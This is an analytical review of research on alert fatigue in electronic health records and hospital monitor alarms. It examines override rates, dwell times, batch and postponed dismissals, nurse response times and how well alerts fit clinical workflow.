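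*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) counted exposure to alerts more fully. The study followed one passive alert at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers indicated at least mild depression. Physicians could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening a link to guidance, or recording what they had done or that the patient had refused treatment or was already receiving it. The study covered 55,649 office visits with 418 physicians between September 2017 and February 2021.

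For each visit, the researchers counted how many non-medication alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days. They divided the visits into four groups of roughly equal size and adjusted for differences between physicians and between patients.

| Alerts seen in previous 90 days | Adjusted chance of a response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125 to 333 | 42.0% |
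| 334 to 720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

Responses rose slightly before falling by half. Other alerts during the same visit had a smaller effect. Physicians responded to the depression alert in 35.2% of visits when it was the only one and in 29.7% when there were at least three others. This difference appeared only in the two middle exposure groups. Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians with little exposure could cope with several alerts at once, while the most exposed already ignored so many that a few more made no difference.

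The study has an advantage over the New York one because the researchers got similar results from a model that removes stable differences between physicians, so physicians who always ignore alerts can't account for the pattern. But the researchers didn't adjust for the date of the visit. Exposure rose over the same months in which responses fell, so anything else that gradually reduced responses could look like an effect of exposure. The 90-day count also grows with the number of patients a physician sees, so it partly measures workload.

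Physicians still took the alert's content into account. The odds of a response rose by about 5% for each point on the depression score, so the odds were about 60% higher for a patient who scored 20 than for one who scored 10. Physicians also responded less often when the patient already had a depression diagnosis on record, which makes sense. A good test of fatigue would be whether the score influenced the physicians who saw the most alerts as strongly as it influenced the others.

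### Responses over time

To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues looked for reminders that had launched during their study and stayed in use for at least six months. Only six had reached enough clinicians to analyze. Acceptance of one, a 2012 flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, peaked early and then dropped, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

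Six reminders are a small sample. Clinicians in the study also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been tired of reminders before any of the six appeared. In that case, acceptance of the six might have been low from the start instead of starting high and then falling.

In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) studied 178 physicians who received alerts inviting them to refer patients to an ongoing clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, the response rate declined from about 50% but was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

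Ancker and colleagues describe this decline as roughly 2.7% per week, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives 2.7% every two weeks. Only the slower rate fits the result. Over 36 weeks, successive falls of 2.7% every two weeks would take a rate of 50% down to about 31%, while weekly falls would take it to about 19%.

The decline fits desensitization, but physicians may also have run out of patients to refer, since over 36 weeks they would have already considered many of the eligible patients they saw regularly. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that referrals fell faster than responses, which could mean that fewer suitable patients remained or that physicians put less effort into each alert. Physicians were randomly assigned to receive the alerts, but that doesn't rule out the effects of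 other changes over the 36 weeks. A trial alert also differs from a safety warning because ignoring it usually does the patient no harm.

Doctors seem to override more alerts over time even when the alerts are less interruptive. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed 993 doctors in Seoul for 18 months after their hospital introduced warnings that never blocked their work. The trend in overrides turned upward around the twelfth month. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise appeared across the hospital and was larger for doctors who received more alerts.

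If doctors were simply becoming desensitized, we would expect acceptance to decline from the start, not after a year. The study also reports that alerts fired more often after the first year, which would fit overload. It did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so doctors may have learned which warnings they could safely ignore. The drug rules' supplier also updated them every month, and the added rules may have been less useful than the original ones.

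Even a long rise in overrides can have a cause other than fatigue. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) covers 342,338 alerts from two Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013. The override rate increased over the decade and reached 89.7% in the final year. But 38.2% of the recorded reactions were non-immune reactions, such as an upset stomach. If such entries built up in patients' records, the alerts would have become less accurate, and a careful doctor would have overridden more of them each year.

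### Habit and how doctors experience fatigue

Ancker and colleagues also found that when a reminder came back for the same patient, the chance of an override was 87.9% if the clinician had overridden it the first time and 51.9% if the clinician had accepted it. This looks like habit, but the clinician may also have the same good reason each time, such as a patient who always refuses the vaccine.

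Clinicians typically overrode about 80% of all reminders, so the 87.9% figure is also less striking than it seems. For drug alerts, the chance of a repeat override was 99.9%, but clinicians overrode more than 99% of all drug alerts.

Interviews can show what doctors were thinking when they saw an alert, which logs don't record. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some described failing to notice alerts, mostly passive ones, because the alerts had become part of the background. Others recognized an alert from its title, color or layout and closed it without reading the rest. Still others found alerts tiring because they took so much effort to interpret.

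Doctors who closed alerts on sight often did not feel fatigued. One described the process as "mindless," cancelling an alert on seeing that it was about a heart tracing or an advance care directive. Many thought they could recognize these alerts quickly and accurately, and some found an alert useful as a brief prompt even though they overrode it immediately. A fast dismissal could therefore reflect either recognition or inattention, which also makes dwell time hard to interpret.

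The doctors' confidence may have been misplaced. Some said allergy and interaction alerts looked alike and took longer to tell apart, and a doctor who relies on appearance could easily confuse them. Participants also reported seeing patients miss doses or receive drugs they were allergic to, and they thought alert fatigue could contribute to such errors. Self-reports also leave out any alerts the doctors never noticed.

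By contrast, doctors consistently described alerts that were hard to interpret as tiring. Some gradually stopped trying to interpret these alerts and dismissed them to save effort. Their logged dwell times would be long at first and short later, and someone who saw only the later entries could wrongly attribute the short times to expertise rather than exhaustion.

The interviews also give evidence of habit and distrust. Some doctors said that a change of role or a mistake made them read alerts again, but one said that complacency returned after a period without incident. Another compared repetitive alerts to the boy who cried wolf. Some became suspicious of alerts in general, so a bad alert can make doctors less receptive to a good one. Doctors rarely complained about the total number of alerts unless the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or arrived several at a time. This fits the New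 York results on repeated alerts and alerts per visit.

New doctors sometimes learned to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues click through them. The mechanisms described earlier don't explain this, because each starts from the clinician's own experience with alerts. A doctor's responses could be poor from the first day in a hospital, so a study that looked for a decline over time would miss the problem.

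Newton and colleagues studied a small sample of junior doctors in city hospitals and had no log data to check the doctors' accounts against. To the researchers' knowledge, none of the doctors used alerts based on artificial intelligence. Overload and distrust depend on how many alerts clinicians see and how often those alerts are wrong, so both could plausibly affect responses to a sepsis score. None of the studies above tested this. Habit might form more slowly if a language model worded each warning differently, but varied wording would also take more effort to read.

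### Tests for fatigue

Ray and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. They found one, in a 2017 review by Kane-Gill and colleagues, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. That number doesn't measure whether clinicians are coping with the alerts. Kane-Gill and colleagues suggested that future studies count inappropriate overrides and measure mental workload or desensitization.

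Ray and colleagues argue that differences in override rates between types of alert can help identify fatigue. A fatigued clinician should dismiss all types at a similar rate, while a clinician who overrides some types much more than others is probably making choices, even if poor ones. Their example is an outpatient study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate.

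Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* describes what appears to be the same study. Providers in the Boston area overrode 52% of more than 157,000 alerts. The types they overrode most included suggestions to switch to a drug on an approved list and warnings about allergies.

Ray and colleagues think these clinicians may have underestimated drug interactions in particular, perhaps because the alerts did not make the danger clear. If so, showing fewer interaction alerts, a common response to fatigue, might do little good and could remove some that patients needed. Making the severity of the interactions more obvious might work better.

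We can test this argument with three types of alert and two hypothetical clinicians. One clinician reads every alert and responds correctly, while the other dismisses 90% of alerts regardless of their content.

| Type of alert | Warranted share | Override rate, careful reader | Override rate, indiscriminate dismisser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Allergy | 10% | 90% | 90% |
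| Kidney dosing | 50% | 50% | 90% |

A hospital that compared only interaction and allergy alerts could not tell the clinicians apart. It would also need to compare kidney dosing alerts, which are warranted far more often. Similar override rates across alert types therefore suggest fatigue only when the types differ in how often their alerts are warranted.

Bryant and colleagues found override rates of 95.1% for interaction alerts and 90.9% for allergy alerts. If Ray and colleagues are right, rates this similar suggest fatigue, but Bryant and colleagues rejected fatigue because they found no link between overrides and alert volume. The data don't settle the question because they don't show what share of overrides was warranted for each alert type. A hospital can't simply take that share from published research, because it ranged from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts alone in the studies covered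 by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

Override rates that differ between types of alert don't rule out fatigue, because doctors can tire of one type and not others. The doctors in Newton and colleagues' study typically described growing tired of particular alerts. A doctor who closes every drug interaction alert unread but considers each allergy alert would look selective in the log and could still miss a dangerous interaction.

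Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences on engagement. A response is appropriate if it was right for the patient, whether the clinician accepted or overrode the alert. The fall has to last because a temporary one might reflect a busy season. Ray and colleagues describe the measure as hypothetical and say it needs testing.

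Suppose a new rule sends doctors 1,000 alerts a month, of which 200 are warranted. At first, the doctors take many alerts at face value, so they follow 160 warranted alerts and 200 unwarranted ones. A year later, they dismiss almost all alerts, following 80 warranted ones and 20 unwarranted ones.

| Period | Warranted alerts followed (of 200) | Unwarranted alerts overridden (of 800) | Appropriate responses | Override rate |
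|---|---|---|---|---|
| First months | 160 | 600 | 76% | 64% |
| A year later | 80 | 780 | 86% | 90% |

The doctors now follow 40% of warranted alerts, down from 80%, yet their rate of appropriate responses to all alerts has risen from 76% to 86%. The rate rose because they make far fewer mistakes with unwarranted alerts, which outnumber warranted ones four to one. A hospital that measured the rate of appropriate responses across all alerts would conclude that its doctors were not fatigued. It would see the decline if it looked only at warranted alerts.

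Measuring the response to warranted alerts takes a lot of chart review. In the Seoul emergency department, reviewers judged about 7% of the sampled alerts relevant. At that rate, they would need to assess about 1,360 alerts to find 100 relevant ones, once for the baseline and again for each later comparison. The baseline would also have to come from before fatigue set in, which is hard to get when the hospital's clinicians already receive thousands of other alerts a year.

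The UCLA depression alert comes close to meeting these requirements. Its trigger was well defined, and its options covered most of the reasonable responses. Physicians responded to 50% to 60% of the alerts each month until the middle of 2019, when the average number of other alerts per visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then declined gradually over many months, starting before a major software upgrade and the Covid-19 pandemic. But Murad and colleagues counted only actions that physicians took within the alert, so a physician who treated the depression but ignored the alert would have contributed to the decline.

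## Fast dismissals, batch dismissals and slow responses

If a doctor closes a pop-up about an overdue potassium test after two seconds and orders the test three hours later, the dwell time is two seconds and the response time is three hours. Alert fatigue should shorten dwell time, because tired clinicians close pop-ups sooner, and lengthen response time, because they get to the problem later or never. A hospital that averaged the two into one measure of speed could miss both changes.

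### How long alerts stay open

In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) introduced dwell time, the length of time an alert stays open, and tested whether they could calculate it from ordinary log files. Using three years of records, they measured 25,965 alerts for 777 different drug interactions and found a median dwell time of 8 seconds. Resident physicians kept alerts open longer than other prescribers did, and prescribers closed the ten most frequent alerts faster than alerts that occurred only once.

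The largest set of figures comes from Duke University Health System in North Carolina, where Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) studied the 75 most common pop-up alerts over 17 months for *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*. The software recorded, to a tenth of a second, when each alert appeared and when the provider closed it. The researchers discarded dwell times (the time between those two moments) over ten minutes, assuming the provider had turned to something else. They also excluded drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, which Duke's system could not time accurately. That left about 1.2 million alerts shown to 3,796 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

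In the hospitals, providers closed 26% of alerts in under two seconds, 67% in under three and 80% in under four. They were slower in outpatient clinics, where they closed 39% in under three seconds. The median was 2.4 seconds for inpatient alerts and 3.6 seconds for outpatient ones. (The article's table also gives an overall median of 2.2 seconds, which can't be right because it is lower than both.)

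| Type of alert | Share of inpatient alerts | Median dwell time, inpatient | Median dwell time, outpatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing workflow data | 49.2% | 2.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Forgotten action | 33.5% | 2.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Billing and documentation | 12.9% | 2.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Patient safety | 4.4% | 5.2 s | 5.3 s |

Providers may have spent longer on safety alerts because they took them more seriously, but these alerts were also much less familiar. On average, each safety alert fired about 50 times a month across the health system, while each of the others fired well over a thousand times. Safety alerts were also more likely to require a typed explanation or a change to an order. Inpatient alerts that needed a typed or menu response had a median dwell time of 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for those that providers simply accepted. Some of the extra time was therefore spent answering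 the alert rather than reading it.

Most providers spent little time on alerts. The median provider saw 12 alerts a month, and the median monthly time spent on them was 49 seconds for inpatient alerts and 28 seconds for outpatient ones. Elias and colleagues concluded that time spent on alerts is unlikely to cause alert fatigue and that interruptions are a more likely cause. Their totals exclude all drug-interaction alerts and the time providers need to resume an interrupted task, so alerts took up more time than these figures show.

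Alerts were also unevenly spread. The busiest 5% of providers saw 41% of all alerts, or about 169 a month each, and spent 13 minutes a month on them. *The Burden of a Highly Targeted Alert*, a 2025 report, describes a more extreme case in which an alert about breast cancer survivors fired 3,550 times in one year to a single clinician. The report gives the acceptance rate as "0.00056%", but even one acceptance would be 0.028%. The figure is probably a proportion, not a percentage, which would mean that the clinician accepted the alert twice.

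Newer measurements of dwell time are scarce, and recent authors still rely on the Duke totals. Khan and Schnipper cite them as showing that inpatient alerts took about 71 hours of providers' time a month, but Duke's table gives 3,524 minutes, or 59 hours. The higher figure matches 73.6% of the 96-hour total, but 73.6% is the inpatient share of alerts, not of time. Providers closed inpatient alerts faster, so those alerts' share of the time was smaller than their share of the count.

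### Whether a short dwell time means an unread alert

Adults read about four words a second. The Duke article includes the text of some of its most common alerts, so we can compare the time needed to read each one with the median dwell time for alerts of its type.

| Alert | Words | Time to read in full | Median dwell time for the type, inpatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer sunglasses to a patient with dilated eyes | 7 | 2 s | 2.2 s |
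| Enter a dosing weight before ordering | 36 | 9 s | 2.1 s |
| Avoid contrast dye in a patient with poor kidney function | 17 | 4 s | 5.2 s |
| Choose irradiated blood for this patient | 30 | 7–8 s | 5.2 s |

Two seconds is enough to read the sunglasses alert but not the 36-word dosing-weight alert. The medians cover every alert of a type, so the dosing-weight alert may have stayed open longer than 2.1 seconds. But it was one of the three most common alerts of its type, and it is unlikely that most providers read all of it each time.

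Elias and colleagues think many of the alerts closed in under two seconds were dismissed out of habit, and they advise hospitals to consider switching off alerts that providers routinely close that fast. A fixed cutoff would count against short, clear alerts, so it makes more sense to compare each alert's dwell time with the length of its text.

Clinicians may also recognize a familiar alert without reading it in full, as some junior doctors in the Australian interviews did. Duke introduced a new alert about high blood pressure during the study, and its median dwell time fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds in the third, where it stayed. Providers had to pick a response from a list, so they may have become faster because they learned where the options were. If they had been paying less and less attention, we might expect dwell time to have kept falling.

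In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (2020), Baysari, Zheng and colleagues directly tested the effect of exposure to alerts. They asked 127 university students to enter 60 prescriptions in the training version of a commercial ordering system. Alerts appeared for 10%, 50% or 80% of the prescriptions, depending on the student's group. All students then entered the same 20 prescriptions and saw the same ten alerts, half of which pointed to a real error. The researchers told them to override irrelevant alerts, cancel the order if the alert was right, and work as fast as they could.

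| Alerts in the first phase | Median dwell time in the second phase | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of prescriptions | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts closed the later ones faster but were no less accurate. The time spent on an alert did not predict whether the response was correct. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students learned they did not need to read the alerts, because nothing happened when they got one wrong. Practice could also explain the difference in speed, since one group had seen only about six alerts before the second phase, compared with 30 and 48 in the other groups, and may still have been learning how the alert window worked.

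The students were better at overriding irrelevant alerts than at canceling wrong orders, with odds of a correct response 4.5 times higher. Reflexive overriding would produce this pattern, but the students' dwell times did not reveal it. This is only a modest test of dwell time as a measure, because students have little clinical knowledge and most of their answers were right.

Short dwell times can also be a sign of good design. Baysari and colleagues cite experiments in which prescribers dealt with alerts faster after designers improved the layout. The experimenters counted the shorter time as a gain in efficiency, but a hospital looking for alert fatigue might see it as a warning sign.

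In other cases the clinician has made the decision before the alert appears. A doctor who has already booked an ECG can tell from the letters "QT" that the alert adds nothing, and is right to dismiss it in two seconds.

Long dwell times are also hard to interpret. The longest in McDaniel and colleagues' data was 4,913 seconds (82 minutes), presumably because the prescriber had left the screen open. One such entry adds as much to a hospital's total dwell time as about 600 alerts at the median of 8 seconds. Duke's ten-minute limit would remove it but would keep an alert left open during a five-minute phone call, which adds as much as 125 typical inpatient alerts. A few open screens barely affect the median, so medians are safer to compare than averages or totals.

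Direct observation is better evidence of whether clinicians read alerts. When Baysari and colleagues followed teams of doctors on ward rounds, about half of the medication orders set off at least one alert, and the doctors rarely read the text. What clinicians do after opening an alert can also show whether they read it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 passive alerts that primary care physicians had opened. The physicians went straight to the patient's record after 28% of the alerts that only gave information, but after 55% of those that recommended a medication, which suggests that they had taken in what the alert was about. When they didn't go to the record, they kept the alert open for a median of 15 seconds, long enough to read a short message and decide that it needed no further action.

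To test whether fast dismissals reflect recognition, a hospital could review the charts behind a sample of fast and slow dismissals of the same alert. Clinicians who recognize the alert and know their patient should dismiss it quickly mainly when it is unwarranted, so warranted alerts should make up a smaller share of the fast dismissals than of the slow ones. If the shares are the same, the speed of dismissal probably had little to do with the patient.

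### Batch dismissals

A batch dismissal can happen in two ways. Some systems gather several warnings on one screen and offer a button that overrides them all. Others show the warnings one after another, and the clinician closes each in rapid succession. Suppose a doctor spends six seconds dismissing three warnings:

| Screen | Warning | Appears | Closes | Logged dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
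| One list with "override all" | A | 10:15:00 | 10:15:06 | 6 s |
| | B | 10:15:00 | 10:15:06 | 6 s |
| | C | 10:15:00 | 10:15:06 | 6 s |
| Separate pop-ups | A | 10:15:00 | 10:15:02 | 2 s |
| | B | 10:15:02 | 10:15:04 | 2 s |
| | C | 10:15:04 | 10:15:06 | 2 s |

The doctor had an average of two seconds per warning on either screen. But the list produces a median dwell time of six seconds, which makes the doctor look three times as careful, and six seconds of work is logged as 18. An analyst should therefore count the list as one event and divide its dwell time by the number of warnings on it.

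To find "override all" actions in a log, the analyst can look for warnings with the same user, patient, opening time and closing time. In a rapid run, the user and patient are the same, but each warning closes a few seconds after the last. There is no established cutoff for "a few seconds", so the analyst can check whether the results change much with a limit of two, three or five seconds. The timestamps also have to be precise. If a system rounds them to the nearest minute, a rapid run looks just like an "override all" action. A log with only the date, which is all the federal minimum requires, can't be used to identify either.

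The vendor or the hospital decides whether to include an "override all" button. If the screen accepts only one answer for the whole list, every list that a clinician overrides will appear as a batch dismissal, however carefully the clinician read it. One answer may also be enough. A new prescription can set off an interaction warning with each of three drugs the patient already takes, and the same blood test may address all three warnings. A doctor might also remove the one dangerous drug on the list and then correctly override the rest together. The override reason is less useful for a batch dismissal, because the doctor picks one reason for several different warnings.

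Rapid runs of dismissals are somewhat better evidence of inattention than batch dismissals, because the software required a separate response to each alert. But runs also depend on how work reaches the clinician. A doctor who signs ten admission orders at once may get ten alerts in a row, while a colleague who signs orders one at a time will never have a run to dismiss. To compare the two fairly, the hospital would have to look only at occasions when several alerts appeared in succession. Within a run, a doctor who spends two seconds on each of four alerts and nine seconds on the fifth was probably telling them apart.

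There is little direct evidence on batch dismissals. The Duke study did not examine them, and the Australian experiment displayed only one alert per order. The closest evidence is the warfarin chart review described earlier. It supports the idea that clusters of noncritical alerts are risky, but it did not establish whether doctors had dismissed the clusters all at once. A hospital that finds many batch dismissals has good reason to examine the alert screen and a sample of charts, but not yet to conclude that its clinicians are fatigued.

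### Postponed alerts that fire again

When a clinician postpones an alert and it fires again, one decision can look like several. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) followed two alerts at seven cancer clinics in North Carolina for a year. One reminded staff to ask patients about smoking, and the other prompted providers to discuss treatment with smokers. Both appeared when someone opened the patient's chart. A postponed alert came back after ten minutes or the next time someone opened the chart.

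Suppose the smoking alert first appears at 9:00 and the nurse postpones it after three seconds, then does the same at 9:10. At 9:20 the patient is in the room, and the nurse asks the questions and completes the alert in 50 seconds. The nurse has responded once, almost 21 minutes after the alert first appeared. An analyst who treats the three appearances as separate alerts will instead find two very fast dismissals and one 50-second response.

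Chen and colleagues could link such entries because the Epic record system gives each alert one identifier that stays the same when the alert returns and another that is new for each appearance. With both, an analyst can measure response time from the first appearance and dwell time separately for each one.

The smoking alert fired 2.7 times for each time staff completed it, and the treatment alert fired 2.1 times. The ratio for the smoking alert ranged from 1.0 at one clinic to 12.7 at another. The researchers divided all firings by all completions, including firings at visits where staff never completed the alert, so these ratios don't measure how many times an alert had to return before someone dealt with it. Staff recorded the smoking alert as complete at only 55% of the visits where it appeared, so the ratio would have been about 1.8 even if the alert had fired once at every visit.

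Postponing an alert does not necessarily save time. At visits where staff postponed the smoking alert, they spent an average of 52 seconds doing so, compared with 53 seconds to complete it. For the treatment alert, postponing took an average of 67 seconds, compared with 50 to complete it. These are totals per visit, so they can include several postponements, and a few screens left open could have raised the averages.

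### Slow responses to bedside alarms

The best-known evidence that fatigue slows responses comes from bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a limit. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients, half in intensive care and half on a general ward, at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Reviewers watched 210 hours of video and classed an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Only 12.9% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 1.0% of those on the ward were actionable.

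The researchers measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially serious alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They counted entering the room or looking through a window or door as a response. They then compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Median response (observed) | Three-quarters answered within (observed) | Response time from statistical model |
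|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
| | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses took longer to respond at every step. On the ward, the observed median response time was lowest after 80 or more alarms. The model shows a steady rise there because a quarter of the responses in that group took almost an hour or longer. The group included only 58 ward alarms, probably from a few patients, so one or two busy afternoons could have had a large effect.

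The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, and a heavy workload could produce the same pattern without fatigue. If a sensor slips off a child's finger while the nurse is busy with someone else, the monitor will keep sounding until the nurse can get there. The patient then has many false alarms and a slow response, but the false alarms did not cause the slow response. A patient's condition could bias the result either way. Very sick children may set off more alarms, but nurses may also hurry to them.

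The same group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients on one unit for 551 hours, enough to take several of these factors into account. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the adjusted median response times:

| Factor | Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Other: 10.4 min |
| Nurse's assignment | One patient: 3.5 min | More than two patients: 10.6 min |
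| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min |
| Type of care | Complex care service: 5.3 min | Other: 11.1 min |
| Earlier alarms from the patient | Some had needed intervention: 5.5 min | None had: 10.7 min |
| Family | Absent: 6.3 min | Present: 11.7 min |

The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response times, which considerably weakens the earlier finding, at least for wards. Staffing mattered far more. Nurses with more than two patients took three times as long to respond as those with one.

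The nurses also seem to have judged which alarms were urgent. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, they reached actionable alarms in under a minute on average. If they were judging urgency, their slow overall average reflected sensible priorities. But only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, so the average for those alarms is based on very few cases. A fast response may also have made an alarm more likely to be counted as actionable. A nurse who arrives while a child's oxygen is still low may adjust the tubing, which makes the alarm actionable, while one who arrives ten minutes later may find that the child has recovered and do nothing.

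The later study doesn't rule out fatigue that builds up over months or years. A two-hour count can detect only a short-term effect, and nurses who are tired of alarms may respond slowly whatever the count. More experienced nurses took twice as long to respond as new ones, which would fit either gradual desensitization or better judgment about which alarms can wait.

### From bedside alarms to on-screen alerts

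These results don't transfer easily to interruptive alerts. A nurse can let an alarm sound while doing another task, so fatigue or workload delays the response. A doctor has to respond to a pop-up before continuing, so the same pressures would lead to a faster click. Waiting also has different consequences, because a child's oxygen level often recovers on its own, while a dangerous pair of drugs stays on the chart until someone changes the order.

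The comparison works better for alerts that reach a clinician who is busy elsewhere, such as a sepsis warning sent to a nurse's phone. The nurse has to decide whether to leave another patient, and that decision probably depends on staffing and on what the nurse already knows, as it did in Philadelphia. A hospital that studied response times to these warnings without recording how many patients each nurse had could easily mistake a staffing problem for fatigue.

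Clinicians can also leave passive alerts for later, but a slow response may mean that nobody saw the alert. In Blecker and colleagues' usability test, seven of 12 providers did not quickly notice the passive version and had to be shown where it was. Others said they put such alerts off and then forgot to go back to them. A log that records only when the alert appeared and when the clinician acted would show the same long delay whether the alert was unnoticed or postponed. If the system also records when the clinician opened the alert, an analyst can tell how much of the delay came before the clinician had read it.

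## Alerts that do not fit the work

Clinicians may dismiss or put off an alert because they can't act on it when it appears. At a hospital group in Singapore, pop-ups prompted nurses to review patients' allergies, but the nurses had no authority to verify allergy records. They dismissed almost all of these alerts, and reading them more carefully would have made no difference. The alerts had poor workflow fit. An alert fits the work if it reaches the person who can act on it, when they can act, in a form they can use.

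### The five rights

*Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records* (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Singapore group revised seven of its pop-ups using the "five rights" of decision support. This checklist calls for the right information, for the right people, at the right points in the workflow, through the right channels (such as the record system or a phone) and in the right formats (such as a pop-up or a dashboard). An alert with the wrong information is irrelevant, while one that fails any of the other four criteria does not fit the workflow.

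| Right | Problem in Singapore | Change | Likely pattern in a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A pop-up asked staff to record that each new inpatient should receive resuscitation | Switched off; staff assume resuscitation unless the record says otherwise | Many overrides in every role and at every hour |
| Person | Allergy alerts went to nurses and missed dentists | Removed nurses, added dentists | Overrides concentrated in one role |
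| Time | Allergy alerts appeared when a doctor opened the order screen just to look | Alerts wait until the doctor orders a drug | Overrides concentrated at one step, with some actions later in the visit |
| Channel | A pop-up about urinary catheters had little effect | Removed; experts preferred staff education | Few actions after the alert, but more when the same advice arrives another way |
| Format | Allergy alerts interrupted doctors' orders | Added a passive reminder earlier in the workflow | Doctors close the alert and take the action on another screen |

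The patterns in the last column are inferred from how each failure should affect responses; Ng and colleagues did not test them. Some also overlap. Overrides concentrated at night may mean that the alert is reaching a covering doctor who doesn't want to change another team's plan, or that it concerns something that can wait until morning. Clinicians interviewed by Khan and Schnipper suggested sending noncritical alerts about daytime needs only to daytime staff. One asked why doctors had to order antiseptic wipes for patients with a central line when a nurse could do it.

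The override reason can help identify an alert that went to the wrong person. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that some reasons involved deferring to another party, although other users often cannot see override reasons. A doctor may therefore believe that a colleague will handle a problem the colleague doesn't know about.

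Hospitals can't always fix alerts that go to the wrong person or come at the wrong time. Khan and Schnipper's participants said that patients' records often omit members of the care team, so the software can't determine who should receive an alert. Clinicians also reach the same information in many ways, so a passive message on any one screen could miss them.

### Refusals and delays in the kidney disease alert

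The alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease, described earlier, appeared when a primary care doctor opened the patient's chart. It would not close until the doctor accepted it, postponed it or gave a reason for overriding it. Its designers chose this moment because it was the only one that all the doctors' workflows shared and when they could still prescribe. But many doctors had not yet seen the patient at that point. One typed that it was too early and that they had never met the patient. Another asked, in capitals, for the alert to be stopped because it kept them from starting a visit.

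*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 firings (59.6%) and postponed another 182. Most of the reasons they chose describe a delay:

| Response | Firings | Share of all firings | Refusal or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 22.7% | Delay |
| Will review chart | 188 | 15.1% | Delay |
| Remind me next visit | 182 | 14.6% | Delay |
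| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 14.4% | Delay |
| Other | 81 | 6.5% | Depends on the comment |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 0.9% | Partial acceptance |

If the selected reasons are taken at face value, 650 of the 742 overrides (88%) were delays. But every specific reason on the menu described something the doctor would do later, so a doctor who disagreed with the advice had to choose "other" or a plan they might not carry out. Some typed comments were clear refusals, such as that the patient did not have kidney disease or had once reacted to the drug with dangerous swelling. Other doctors wrote that a specialist was managing the patient's blood pressure. They were also refusing, but their reason does not show whether the advice was right.

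A doctor who postpones an alert may later have good reason to refuse it. If a repeat measurement is normal, the patient may not need the drug. But doctors could also postpone an alert to avoid acting on it, because "remind me next visit" was the only way to decline without giving a reason. They postponed the alert more than once in 18 of the 182 cases, sometimes over several visits.

The alert was part of a randomized trial at 15 clinics, in which the software ran silently for doctors in the comparison group. Patients whose doctors saw the alert had a significantly larger improvement in blood pressure. They were also more likely to receive care that matched its advice (49.9% against 34.6%). An alert that doctors override most of the time can therefore still help patients.

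The researchers suggest that the alert may have influenced orders that doctors placed elsewhere in the record. That would fit the idea that many overrides were delays, but the difference between the groups amounts to only about 157 of the 1,029 patients who received the intervention. Doctors signed roughly 114 blood tests and some drug orders inside the alert, which could account for much of the difference. Checking the patients' charts would show how often doctors acted after overriding the alert.

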